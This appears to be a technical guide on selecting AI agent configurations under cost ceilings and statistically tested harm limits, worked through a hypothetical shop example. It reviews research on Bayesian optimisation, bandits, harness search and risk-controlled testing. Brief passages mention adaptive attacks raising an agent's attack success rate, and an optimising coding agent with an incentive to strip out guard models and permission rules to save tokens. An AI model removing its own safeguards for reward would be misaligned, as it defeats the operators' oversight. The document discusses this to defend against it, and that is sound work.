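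Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved in 30 to 70% of attempts. A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, can't help rank them. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p(1 − p)*, which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.05 at 5%.

On seven benchmarks, this filter removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, and the ranking on the remaining tasks correlated with the full-set ranking at 0.90 to 0.99. Random subsets of the same size sometimes did as well but were less dependable. On one web-browsing benchmark, their correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 depending on which tasks were drawn. For the software-repair tasks, the filter would save about $94 of the $163 if the remaining tasks cost the same on average as the removed ones.

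Before the filter can work, at least five to ten agents have to run the full benchmark to establish the pass rates, and stable results require closer to fifteen. The filter also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and only 4 of SciCode's 65 tasks fell in that range.

### Why a smaller test can miss the harm

The filter preserves the order of agents much better than their scores, so Ndzomga advises against using it for claims about absolute ability. A safety gate depends on such a claim, because the shop has to know whether an agent's harmful rate is below 1%. E could do less harm than D and still exceed that limit.

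The filtered tasks may even rank configurations wrongly on harm, because the filter selects tasks by success. In the earlier example, the guarded large model (B) did harm on 5% of the 20 risky requests and the guarded small model (D) on 30%, while each did harm once in the other 980. If every harmless episode counts as a success, the two configurations average 82.5% success on the risky requests. That is above the filter's 70% limit, so the filter would discard all 20. The remaining tasks would show at most one harmful episode for each configuration, and D would look as safe as B although it does harm three and a half times as often across all 1,000 requests.

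A random subset avoids this bias but gives fewer chances to observe harm. Configuration E, which causes harm in 0.4% of episodes, has a 2% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without harm and a 20% chance of completing 400 without harm.

The shop can instead use a short test for success and a separate risk test for harm. If it wrote 200 requests like the risky 20 and ran every candidate on them, B would do harm about 10 times and D about 60 times, an obvious difference. The 200 episodes would cost only $14 with D. The shop can convert the result into a rate for ordinary traffic with the same weighting it used for attacks. The risk test finds only the kinds of harm its writers thought of, so the shop can use it to compare candidates during a search but still needs the final test.

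### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for finding good settings when each test is expensive. It works as follows:

1. Test a few configurations spread evenly across the possible settings.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. For every untested configuration, the model gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty, which is smaller close to configurations already tested.
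3. Calculate how much each untested configuration can be expected to improve on the best result so far, and test the most promising one.
4. Add the new result, fit the model again, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The third step has to balance a good prediction against an uncertain one. Suppose the shop is looking for a lower cost and its best configuration so far costs $0.13. If the model predicts a cost *m* with standard deviation *s*, the expected improvement is

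*(0.13 − m) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (0.13 − m) ÷ s,*

and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the normal distribution. A configuration with a predicted cost of $0.12 and a standard deviation of $0.01 has an expected improvement of $0.011. One with a predicted cost of $0.15 and a standard deviation of $0.06 has an expected improvement of $0.015. The method tests the second, because it may turn out to be far cheaper than predicted, and if it doesn't, the shop has lost only the price of one test.

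With several measures there is no single best result to improve on, so the search looks for configurations that enlarge the hypervolume, which is the size of the region of results that at least one tested configuration matches or beats, measured from a worst acceptable point. If the shop measures only cost and success, with $0.40 and 70% as the worst acceptable values, configuration C covers a rectangle of 0.35 × 0.08 = 0.028. Adding E raises the covered area to 0.047. Adding D changes nothing, because C is cheaper and succeeds more often. If the shop also measures harm, D adds to the hypervolume, because it does less harm than C and costs less than E.

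In *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025) applied this method to systems that answer questions by looking up passages in a long document. They searched over choices such as the language model, the model that finds the passages, the length of the passages and how random the output is. Each search tested 50 configurations, the first 20 spread evenly and the other 30 chosen by the method. One task used an accounting handbook of over 1,000 pages, with 30 questions for the search and 20 for the final test. The other used medical texts, with 43 questions for the search and 43 for the final test.

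The search aimed for low cost, low delay, safety and alignment. On both tasks, Bayesian optimisation reached a larger hypervolume than random or evenly spread choices. Its lead began after the 20th configuration, when the algorithm began selecting which configurations to test. A version designed for noisy measurements did best. Barker and colleagues found configurations that were much cheaper and faster with little loss of safety or alignment. No configuration was best on both tasks, so a deployer would have to repeat the search for its own work.

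"Safety" here means faithfulness, or how well the retrieved passages support the claims in an answer, scored from 0 to 100. "Alignment" means how helpful the answer is. Neither score would detect an unauthorised refund, because both rate only the answer. Trustwise, which employs four of the six researchers, supplies the software that calculates both scores.

Every answer has a faithfulness score, so 30 questions give the statistical model 30 scores to fit, but harmful actions are rare and most short tests contain none. A 30-episode test would have a 48% chance of showing no harm from configuration C, the most harmful in the shop's table, and an 89% chance of showing none from E. Such results would give the model almost no information. The shop's risk test would help here too, because harm is common enough in it to provide useful data.

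### Dividing a fixed budget among candidates

Bayesian optimisation chooses which configurations to test, and a bandit method decides how many tests each one gets. Bandit methods are named after the problem of a gambler who has a limited number of coins and has to find the best of several slot machines.

Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, developed a method called CoPSI for finding the Pareto frontier on a fixed budget when some configurations cost more to test than others. It first tests every candidate a small number of times. It then picks the one whose status is clearest, such as a configuration that another beats by a wide margin on every measure, and marks it as dominated or as part of the frontier. That configuration needs no more tests, and the money goes to those still undecided. In each round, the total number of tests for each remaining configuration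 is

*budget ÷ (L × cost of testing every remaining configuration once),*

where *L* is a constant that depends on how many configurations there are at the start and how much their costs differ. For the shop's five configurations, *L* is about 4. With a budget of $500, each configuration first gets 141 episodes. If the status of B, the most expensive, is settled first, the total for each of the others rises to 229 episodes, and if A follows, it rises to 504.

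The researchers tried CoPSI on recorded results from simple question-answering tasks. They had 108 configurations for grade-school mathematics and 132 for physical common sense, made by combining 9 or 11 models with different prompts, output limits and levels of randomness. Many of these configurations performed almost identically, so the main test used only 14 of them. At the largest budget, CoPSI identified the wrong frontier in 0.4% of repetitions for mathematics, compared with 2.6% when every configuration got the same number of tests. For common sense, the rates were 14.8% and 27.0%. At the smallest budgets, equal testing did about as well, because CoPSI sometimes dropped configurations based on a few noisy results.

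Accounting for costs contributed only a small part of this gain. A similar method that ignored costs had error rates of 0.6% and 16.4%. However, the configurations in this experiment cost similar amounts to test, while the shop's most expensive configuration costs almost seven times as much as its cheapest.

Xue and colleagues measured accuracy and speed, not safety. Their theory implies that configurations would be harder to compare on harm, because the budget needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. Halving the gap takes about four times the money. D and E differ by 9 percentage points in success but only 0.3 in harm. Even allowing for the smaller random variation of rare events, the shop would need about 30 times as many episodes to tell them apart on harm as on success.

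A second method from the same work, CoHV-UCB, chooses a configuration for each new request. It favours the highest quality per unit of cost, so it has the same defect as success per dollar. It also has to try each configuration at least once on real requests, so the shop should use it only with configurations that have already passed the gate.

### A coding agent that rewrites the harness

The methods so far choose among settings that someone has listed. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) instead had a coding agent, Claude Code, write new harnesses. In each round, the agent reads the earlier harnesses, their scores and the logs of their model calls, then makes one structural change. It might rewrite the prompt, add a second call to check the answer, or skip that check when the first answer looks certain.

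Each new harness goes through the quickest checks first. A program rejects code that uses forbidden functions. Another program then runs the harness with a simulated model, which catches about 90% of malformed harnesses in under a second. If the harness passes both checks, it runs on 50 real examples. It replaces the current best if its reward, which combines accuracy, safety and token use, is higher. The agent proposed about 100 harnesses for each ordinary task, and about 30 passed all the checks.

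The search covered seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, coding and database queries, and three safety tasks. Each task had 50 examples for the search and 50 others for the final test. Mukherjee and Tanjim searched with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and then tested the resulting harnesses on 12 models. The table gives averages over the 12 models, with accuracy measured on the ordinary tasks, safety on the safety tasks, and tokens on all ten.

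| Search | Accuracy | Safety score | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, safety and tokens together | 53.9% | 0.781 | 572 |
| Accuracy first, then tokens | 52.0% | 0.735 | 667 |
| Together, without the token penalty | 51.2% | 0.748 | 641 |
| Together, without the logs | 53.9% | 0.754 | 640 |
| Together, without task-specific safety instructions | 52.8% | 0.716 | 620 |
| Accuracy only | 47.8% | 0.569 | about 460 |

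In the main comparison, between the first two rows, searching on all the objectives together gave better accuracy and safety with 95 fewer tokens per example than searching for accuracy and then cutting tokens. A plausible explanation is that the two-phase search commits to a design before it considers tokens. In a fact-checking task, its first phase settled on a harness that always made two calls, and the second phase could only trim that harness, to about 1,483 tokens per example. The joint search found a design that made one call and continued only if the claim was ambiguous, which used about 536 tokens per example. A team that designs its agent for task success and considers cost only afterwards could get stuck in the same way.

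The size of the advantage is uncertain. The two-phase search did better on coding, multiple-choice questions and recognising names in text. The error bars are also about seven times too small, because Mukherjee and Tanjim divide the spread among 12 models by the square root of 600, the number of trials, instead of the square root of 12. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced the model that proposed the harnesses, the combined score on one safety task rose from 0.530 to 0.953, while the coding score fell from 0.606 to 0.372. Given changes this large, a difference of a few points between two searches could easily be chance.

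### The safety gain over accuracy-only search

The largest gap in the table, 0.781 against 0.569 for safety, doesn't show how much a search gains from having safety as a separate goal. The accuracy-only method never searched on the safety tasks and used a hand-written starting harness there, so the gap shows what a search adds to an unimproved harness. The best rival, TextGrad, which improves only the prompt, reached 0.747 on the same tasks, about three points below the top score.

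The safety score is the average of two rates: how often the system refuses unsafe requests and how often it helps with safe ones. Whether a request is unsafe depends on the user, as when someone who has said they have hepatitis asks the system to buy a bottle of tequila. Averaging prevents a harness from getting the highest score by refusing everything, but a score of 0.781 could mean that the system helps with every safe request and refuses only 56% of the unsafe ones, or the reverse.

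The joint search was more accurate than the accuracy-only search on four of the seven ordinary tasks and less accurate on the other three. It scored 33 points higher on coding and 17 points higher on database queries, where none of the accuracy-only search's harnesses was valid code. It scored 12 points lower on both multiple-choice questions and recognising names. It also used more tokens on six of the seven tasks, although only the joint search penalised token use.

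To rank the methods, Mukherjee and Tanjim use a joint score,

*J = 6 × accuracy × safety ÷ ln(tokens).*

The joint search scored 0.482 on average over the ten tasks, ahead of TextGrad at 0.422. On seven public benchmarks not used in the search, it scored 0.461 and the best rival 0.377. But *J* uses each method's average safety score for every task. At equal accuracy and tokens, a method with a safety score of 0.781 gets a 37% higher *J* than one with 0.569, even on database queries that involve no safety decision. The accuracy-only method therefore scores lower on every task because it doesn't search for safety. The logarithm also limits the effect of tokens, since going from 500 to 2,000 lowers *J* by only 18%. The joint search remained first on the ten tasks under seven other scoring formulas and among the top three on the public benchmarks, so its overall lead doesn't depend on this formula.

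### What the reward pays for safety

During the search, a different formula decides which harness wins:

*R = accuracy + safety − tokens ÷ 100,000.*

Accuracy and safety run from 0 to 1, so using 1,000 more tokens offsets a gain of one percentage point in either. DeepSeek V4 Pro's output costs $3.48 per million tokens, or about a third of a cent per 1,000. At that price, the search favors a configuration that is one point less safe if it saves slightly more than a third of a cent per episode. If a point of safety means one fewer harmful episode in 100, avoiding a harmful episode is worth about 35 cents under this reward.

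If the shop chose by this reward, it would remove its guard model. Adding the guard to the small model costs $0.02 per episode, about the price of 5,700 tokens, which lowers the reward by 5.7 points. The guard also lowers success by 2 points and raises safety, the share of harmless episodes, by only 1.7 points. C has the highest reward of the five configurations, but it is the only one that fails the gate.

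An appendix repeats this reward but also gives another formula, which omits safety and penalizes 1,000 tokens as much as a loss of 10 points of accuracy. This makes the exchange rate less clear, so a deployer who reuses the system should check which formula the code applies.

A better design for the shop would run the risk test during the search and reject any candidate that does too much harm. The shop should also keep its permission rules and guard model outside the code that the coding agent can edit. Otherwise, an agent rewarded for saving tokens has an incentive to remove them, and a short test without risky requests would not reveal the problem.

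The search also costs money. Mukherjee and Tanjim count 9.2 million tokens for testing candidates during the joint search and call the coding agent's token use negligible. That is doubtful, because the agent typically read 82 files before each proposal. If it read 1,000 tokens from each file, about 700 proposals would add about 57 million tokens, roughly six times the number they counted.

### A shortlist with flattering scores

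The few promising configurations that a search finds probably have scores that are too high. Suppose 30 harnesses all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the shop tests each on 50 examples. By chance, the best will score about 83% on average, but it would fall back to about 70% on new examples. This error grows as the search compares more candidates or tests each on fewer examples.

Mukherjee and Tanjim guard against the effect of selection by reporting results on examples that the search never used. Their harness for database queries was 70.3% accurate on the search examples with Claude Haiku 4.5, but averaged 36.8% on the test examples across 12 models. Much of that drop may come from the change of models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of selection. They still show how far a search score can be from the accuracy a deployer gets with other models and examples.

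The same error makes harmful configurations look safe. If the shop tested 50 configurations that each do harm in exactly 1% of episodes, there would be a 77% chance that at least one showed four or fewer harmful episodes in 1,000, which would look as good as E's result. The shop should therefore test the shortlisted configurations on fresh episodes, and account for how many it has tried, before deciding whether any passes the gate.

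## Testing whether a configuration really passes the gate

D had 7 harmful episodes in 1,000, which is below the shop's 1% gate, and it costs about half as much as E. But the gate applies to D's true rate, over all the traffic it will ever handle, and 1,000 episodes are only a sample. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would have seven or fewer harmful episodes in such a sample about 22% of the time. D's result could easily be luck, so the shop needs a stricter test than comparing the measured rate with the gate.

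### From a count to an upper limit

After *n* clean episodes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate *p* is about *3 ÷ n*, as explained earlier. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting the chance of a clean result to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0*, and for small rates *ln(1 − p)* is almost exactly *−p*.

The shop therefore needs about 3,000 episodes without harm to show that a rate is below 0.1%. Running them costs $390 with E and $900 with A, excluding the cost of judging them. Many acceptable configurations would still fail this test. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without harm. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

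If the test did find harm, the upper limit is the rate at which *x* or fewer harmful episodes would have a 5% chance of occurring:

*Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed from k = 0 to k = x.*

A spreadsheet can solve this with the inverse beta function. For E, which did harm in 4 of 1,000 episodes, BETA.INV(0.95, 5, 996) gives a 95% upper limit of 0.91%. The table shows this limit and a stricter 99% limit for every configuration. The p-value is the chance that a configuration with a true harm rate of exactly 1% would do harm in as few episodes or fewer. A p-value of 5% or less is equivalent to a 95% upper limit of 1% or less.

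| Configuration | Harmful in 1,000 | 95% upper limit | 99% upper limit | p-value | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 0.63% | 0.84% | 0.3% | $0.34 |
| E | 4 | 0.91% | 1.16% | 2.9% | $0.13 |
| A | 6 | 1.18% | 1.45% | 13% | $0.30 |
| D | 7 | 1.31% | 1.59% | 22% | $0.07 |
| C | 24 | 3.36% | 3.78% | over 99.9% | $0.05 |

At 95% confidence, only B and E pass. D, the cheapest configuration to pass on its measured rate, now fails, but this doesn't mean it is unsafe. If its measured rate stayed at 0.7%, a test of about 3,100 episodes, costing about $220, would be enough to pass it. A longer test wouldn't pass C if its measured rate stayed the same, because that rate is more than twice the limit.

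E passes narrowly, since a fifth harmful episode would have raised its upper limit to 1.05%. If E's true rate is 0.4%, it would pass a test of 1,000 episodes only 63% of the time, but a test of 2,000 episodes 94% of the time. The shop should do this calculation before choosing the test size, because a test that is too small will often reject a good configuration.

The mean cost is also an estimate. E's mean of $0.13 has a standard error of about $0.007, so its 95% upper limit is about $0.14, well under the $0.20 ceiling.

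A limit on disclosures is harder to test. E disclosed a customer's address once in 1,000 episodes, which gives an upper limit of 0.47% on its disclosure rate. If the shop adopted the separate 0.1% limit discussed earlier, E would need about 4,750 episodes with no more than one disclosure to pass. Those episodes would cost more than $600 before judging, so it makes sense to restrict the order tool first.

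### Five tests, five chances of a mistake

A 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad configuration applies to one test. If the shop tests five bad configurations independently at 5% each, the formula for repeated attacks gives a 23% chance that at least one passes. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives the example of 50 tests at 1% each, which produce at least one false pass 39.5% of the time. The shop can't avoid the problem by picking E from the table and then testing only E on the same episodes, because it would have picked E partly because E did well on them.

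The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowance for error equally among the tests. With five configurations, each test gets 1% instead of 5%, so the shop has to use the 99% upper limits. The correction works even if the results are related, as they will be if all five configurations handle the same requests.

Only B passes at 99%, but its cost of $0.34 is above the ceiling, so the shop can't deploy any of the configurations. Part of the reason is that the shop used a fifth of the allowance to test C, which never had a realistic chance of passing. But even if the shop had tested only D and E, at 2.5% each, E's p-value of 2.9% would have been slightly too high.

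### Testing in a fixed order

The shop can do better by testing the configurations one at a time and stopping at the first failure. Suppose it ranks them from least to most harmful using its earlier risk test, which used different requests, and gets the order B, E, A, D, C. It can now run each test at the full 5% significance level. B passes with a p-value of 0.3% and E passes with 2.9%. A fails with 13%, so the shop stops without testing D or C. Of the two that passed, only E is within the cost ceiling, so the shop chooses E.

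This method needs no correction for the number of configurations. It tests them in order and stops at the first failure, so a false pass can happen only if the first configuration whose true rate exceeds the gate wrongly passes its test. The chance of that is at most 5%.

The shop must set the order without looking at the test results. Sorting the table by harmful episodes would also put B and E first, but it would put the luckiest configuration first even if all of them were bad. If all five had a true rate of exactly 1%, at least one would pass about 14% of the time.

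Any order fixed in advance is valid, but with a poor one the shop may pass no configurations. If it started with C, the cheapest, C would fail and the procedure would end. If it started with B and B's true rate is 0.2%, B would have a 5% chance of failing, in which case the shop would never test E. Since B is too expensive to deploy, the shop could have left it out and started with E, as long as it decided this beforehand.

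Another option is to test B and E at 2.5% each and transfer B's 2.5% to E if B passes. E would then be tested at 5%, as before. If B failed, E would still be tested at 2.5%.

### What Learn then Test guarantees

These procedures are part of a general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out in *Learn then Test* (2021). The deployer chooses a limit *α* on the risk and an allowance *δ* for error. The method starts by assuming that every configuration exceeds the limit, and calculates a p-value for each. It then applies a procedure, such as Bonferroni or the fixed order, that keeps the chance of one or more false passes at or below *δ*. The result is a set of configurations that pass, with this guarantee:

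*P(every configuration in the set has a true risk of at most α) ≥ 1 − δ.*

Because the guarantee covers the whole set at once, the deployer can choose any configuration in it, even by comparing costs on the same test data. If the set is empty, the method recommends no configuration.

The probability describes how the procedure performs over many possible test samples. It does not mean that E has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose 1,000 shops each tested a configuration with a true rate just above 1%. Nearly 29 of them would pass it, and all of those passes would be wrong. How often a pass is right also depends on how many of the tested configurations were good.

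The guarantee holds for any valid p-value, but some need far more data than others. The simplest general formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is

*p-value = exp(−2n(α − measured rate)²)*

when the measured rate is below *α*. With this formula, E would need about 41,600 episodes to pass at its measured rate of 0.4%, at a cost of about $5,400. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a stronger formula that combines two inequalities, but it still gives E a p-value of 7.8%, which fails at 5%. Both formulas also work for losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of facts that an answer gets wrong. When each episode is simply harmful or harmless, the exact binomial calculation is valid and more powerful. A deployer who uses ready-made software should check which formula it applies, because here the choice decides whether E passes.

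### Separating the search from the test

Fixed-order testing needs a good order, which is difficult to guess when a search has produced thousands of configurations. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use one part of the data to find the order and another part to run the test:

1. Split the data at random into an optimisation set and a testing set.
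2. On the optimisation set, search for configurations on the Pareto frontier of all the measures, including cost.
3. Calculate a p-value for each of these on the optimisation set, and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. On the testing set, calculate new p-values and test the configurations in that order, stopping at the first failure.
5. Among those that passed, choose the one with the lowest cost.

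If there are several limits, such as one for refunds and one for disclosures, the method uses the largest of a configuration's p-values. Testing several limits this way needs no further correction, because a configuration passes only if it meets every limit.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried Pareto Testing on BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they made faster by skipping some of its computation. From 6,480 combinations of settings, they wanted the one that used the least computation while keeping the loss of accuracy under a limit, with at most a 10% chance of exceeding that limit. Over repeated random splits on five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing found settings that used less computation than those found by the other methods with a guarantee. Choosing the settings that used the least computation among those that met the limit on the available data exceeded the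 limit more than 10% of the time.

A Bonferroni correction would be too strict with this many candidates. Dividing 5% among 6,480 configurations gives each a significance threshold of 0.0008%. A configuration with no harm in 1,000 episodes has a p-value of 0.004% against the shop's gate, so even a perfect result would fail the test.

Splitting the episodes leaves fewer for the test. If the shop had only 1,000 episodes for each configuration and kept half for the search, E would probably show about 2 harmful episodes in the remaining 500. Its upper limit would then be 1.25%, and it would fail the gate. For rare harm, the shop should run the full 1,000 test episodes in addition to those it uses for the search.

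The guarantee also covers any random mixture of the configurations that passed. The shop could send a third of its traffic to B and the rest to E, which would cost exactly $0.20 on average, or $105 per harmful episode avoided. But a rule that sends only risky requests to B would be a new configuration that the shop would have to test separately.

In a later version, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, direct the search towards configurations that are likely to pass without being safer, and therefore more expensive, than necessary. They first calculate the highest measured rate that would pass a single test:

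*α − √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2m),*

where *m* is the number of test cases. With a limit of 5%, a 10% allowance and 5,000 cases, this is 3.5%. The search then looks for Pareto-optimal configurations within a range around that rate. The range allows for chance variation in the search data, so it is narrower when there are more of them. The final test uses a fixed order and separate data, as before. In one comparison, evaluating 50 configurations this way did as well as a grid of more than 6,000.

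The shop would gain less from this. The highest count that passes in its test is 4 in 1,000, so it would look for measured rates around 0.4%. But a configuration whose true rate is 0.4% would typically show from 1 to 8 harmful episodes in 1,000. A, B, D and E all fall within this range, so it excludes only C.

### What the guarantee assumes

The p-values assume that episodes are independent. If the shop ran 100 requests ten times each and every repeat had the same outcome, it would have only 100 independent results. A clean test would then give an upper limit of 3%, not 0.3%. Several requests from the same customer can cause a similar problem. The shop can avoid it by drawing one episode per customer at random.

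Test episodes must also resemble the traffic the agent will handle. Suppose three of E's four harmful episodes came from the 20 risky requests described earlier, such as a change of address just before a refund. If these requests grew from 2% of traffic to 6%, E's harmful rate would rise from 0.4% to 1.0%, even though the agent had not changed. A busy season or a new refund policy could easily cause such a shift.

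Finally, the judge must label the episodes correctly. If it missed even one harmful episode from E, then E should have failed the gate.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker breaks the assumption of unchanged traffic by choosing requests after seeing how the agent behaves. Future traffic then depends on which configuration the shop deploys. When CAISI and AISI developed attacks against one specific agent, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81% without any change to the agent. A larger test sample would have estimated the success rate of the old attacks more precisely, without showing how often the new ones would succeed.

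The shop's 1,000 episodes contained no attacks, so E's upper limit of 0.91% applies only to ordinary requests. Under the earlier assumption that 0.5% of episodes are attacks and 20% of them succeed, the total comes to 1.01%, just over the gate. If 81% of attacks succeeded, the total would be 1.3%.

The shop can therefore deploy E under a gate that covers ordinary requests, but it has not shown that E's rate of harmful episodes would stay below 1% with attacks included. If management wants one gate to cover both, the shop should plan a test of 2,000 episodes from the start. With 8 harmful episodes in that test, the upper limit on E's rate would be 0.72%. Adding attacks would keep the total below 1% if they succeed 20% of the time, but not if they succeed 81% of the time. Against attackers who keep improving, the shop needs controls that don't depend on a measured rate, such as a rule that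 a person must approve large refunds.

### Paying for the choice of a cheaper model

In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) apply these methods to a choice between compressed models. They ask when a hospital can replace a large model with a compressed version of it. Their test consists of 2,500 decisions about whether to accept a piece of information extracted from a patient's case report.

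In a system called CERTA, the compressed model decides first. The system uses that decision if the model's scores for the two answers differ by at least a set threshold. Otherwise, the full model decides. The aim is for at most 5% of the decisions left to the compressed model to differ from the full model's, with a 10% allowance for error.

For each of eleven models, Lazem and Teahan chose the cheaper of two compressed versions. They also tried 50 thresholds for each version, separately for "accept" and "reject" decisions. They count every one of these options in the correction:

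*10% ÷ (2 versions × 50 thresholds × 2 decisions) = 0.05% for each test.*

Choosing between two versions halves the allowance for each test, but this requires little extra data. If the compressed model never disagreed with the full one, it would need 149 decisions to pass, compared with 135 without the halving. The number of decisions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so doubling the options again would add only about 14 more.

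With the exact guarantee, the system built on Qwen2.5-72B cost 26.7% as much as the full model, compared with 25.8% in a looser analysis. The exact version also splits the data and uses only one decision per patient, so the difference isn't due only to the choice of guarantee. Across all eleven models, costs ranged from 26.7% to 48.4% with the exact guarantee and from 25.8% to 40.2% without it.

These costs are based on the number of bits used to store each of the model's numbers, so they aren't prices or measured running costs. They also leave out the compressed model's work on decisions that the system then passes to the full model. For the compressed model that passed on the most decisions, about 20%, including this work would raise the cost by about 5 percentage points.

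Testing "accept" and "reject" separately was important because, with a single threshold for both, one model met the 5% limit overall even though 17.4% of its "reject" decisions differed from the full model's. When the mix of decisions changed, a single threshold could also break the limit, while separate thresholds kept the risk under control. The shop could likewise guard against seasonal changes by testing refund requests and tracking questions separately, though each group would need enough episodes of its own.

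CERTA certifies that a compressed model agrees with the full model, not that it is correct. If the full model wrongly accepts something, a compressed model that also accepts it counts as a success. A deployer can use this kind of test to replace a model that has already passed a safety gate, but the limit on new disagreements has to fit within the margin the original model left under the gate's limit. A 5% limit on disagreements would be far too loose for the shop.

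### Checking the results as they arrive

All the tests so far assume the shop checks the results only once, at a sample size fixed in advance. A configuration with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 2.9% chance of passing after 1,000 episodes. If the shop responds to a failed test by running another 1,000 episodes and testing all 2,000 together, the overall chance of a false pass rises to 5.6%. If it keeps adding episodes and checking indefinitely, the configuration will eventually pass.

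Methods that stay valid under continuous checking treat the evidence as the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each episode will be harmless, at odds that would be fair if the harmful rate were exactly 1%. With one fixed betting strategy, the balance grows by 0.505% after each harmless episode and halves after each harmful one. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the gambler can't expect to profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can check the balance after every episode and pass the configuration as soon as the balance reaches $20.

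This freedom requires more data. With E's results, the gambler would have only about $9.40 after 1,000 episodes. If harm continued at the same rate, E would pass after about 1,330 episodes.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses this idea to decide which of a model's outputs to release while the organisation continues to train it. Each output has a confidence score, and a fixed rule checks whether the output is acceptable. The method keeps a separate balance for each of several confidence thresholds and divides the allowance for error among them. It then uses the most permissive threshold whose balance has reached its target, or releases nothing if none has.

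Their theorem bounds the failure rate among released outputs at all times simultaneously, with probability at least *1 − 2δ*. The bound is the target rate plus slack that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of outputs released, with more slack added if the model's behaviour drifts. With 1,000 outputs and a *δ* of 5%, the main part of the slack is about 7 percentage points times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, which is too loose to be useful for a 1% gate.

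The method's betting rule also suits common failures better than rare ones. It bets very little when the measured rate is below the limit by a small absolute amount, such as 0.4% against a limit of 1%. With that rule, a configuration with E's record would need about 82,000 episodes to pass, even if the shop tested only one threshold. The fixed bet described above is a better choice for the shop.

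In their main experiments, Khosravi and Huo set failure-rate limits of 5 to 25% on eight benchmarks in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Their method stayed within the limit in every run and released about 53% of outputs on average. Learn then Test released nothing on three of the eight benchmarks. These results depend on a rule that labels every output correctly, and they leave imperfect judges for later work. If such a rule could run before release, the shop would use it to block bad refunds, so the method is more useful where outputs can only be checked after release.

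Khosravi and Huo also rearranged the test questions into difficult orders, so that early results were a poor guide to later ones. Learn then Test, which assumes that the traffic stays the same, broke its limit in 40 of 160 runs. Conformal Selective Acting never broke its limit, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. This contradicts Khosravi and Huo's description of it as the only method that both kept to the limit and released outputs in every setting. The rearranged questions imitate changing traffic, so they don't show how either method would perform against an attacker who responds to the agent.

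## Recording the decision and testing it again after deployment

The shop can now choose configuration E, but in a year everyone may have forgotten why. A written record lets an outsider check the choice and helps the shop work out which tests to repeat when a price, a model or the traffic changes.

### What the record should contain

| Entry | For configuration E |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Dated versions of both models, the router, the guard model and the harness; reasoning effort; the full prompt, tool descriptions and permission rules |
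| Cost | Mean of $0.13; fresh input, cached input and output tokens for each model; the price list and its date |
| Limits | 20 model calls per episode, both in the test and in use |
| Test traffic | 1,000 requests from 1,000 customers, with dates; no attacks; 200 staged attacks in a separate test |
| Judge | The person or model that labelled the episodes, with version number and error rates |
| Results | 850 successes; 3 mistaken refunds; 1 disclosure; 24 of 960 legitimate requests refused; 40 of 200 attacks successful |
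| Gate | 1% harmful episodes at 95% confidence; who chose it, when and why |
| Ceiling | Mean of $0.20 for the agent's own costs; who chose it, when and why |
| Order of testing | B, E, A, D, C, with proof that the shop fixed it before the test |
| Rejected candidates | B passed the gate but costs $0.34; A failed the gate; the shop stopped before D and C |

For the configuration, the shop should store the files themselves, because a description of a prompt is not enough to rerun it.

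An outsider needs the last two entries to judge E's result. E passed with a p-value of 2.9%, which is enough only because the shop fixed the order beforehand. Without proof that it did, an auditor who learned that the shop had five candidates would apply the Bonferroni correction, and E would fail. If the five were chosen from a larger search, the record should also state how many configurations the shop tried and show that the final test used fresh episodes.

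The record should name who set the gate and the ceiling, because whoever runs the agent benefits from loose limits. Abbas and colleagues argue that the operator should not choose the limits and the prices of harm alone. Regulators, independent reviewers or the people who bear the risk could take part, and the operator should at least publish the numbers and the reasons for them.

If the shop prices harm, it should also record whose losses the price covers. Abbas and colleagues want the price to cover everyone a failure affects. If a $40 refund went to the wrong customer, they would count the net damage, such as the time staff spend recovering the money, because the $40 has only changed hands. The earlier calculation used $40, which is what the shop loses. Either figure can be reasonable, but an outsider has to know which one the shop used.

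### What the published guidance asks for

Abbas and colleagues propose a minimum reporting set to go with RADE, their rule of maximising net value within limits on severe harm. It covers task success, how well the system recognises cases it should hand over, failures by severity, resource cost, oversight load, stability after updates, handling of stored memories, and the quality of retrieved evidence. Oversight load includes how often people review the agent's work, how often it retries, and how long a case takes to resolve. The shop's results table has no column for oversight load, although the staff time spent on E's failures costs more than running the agent.

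CAISI published the first draft of a more general guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide's practices are voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including deployers. The comment period closed on 31 March. *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and links to the first draft, which suggests that NIST had not yet replaced it.

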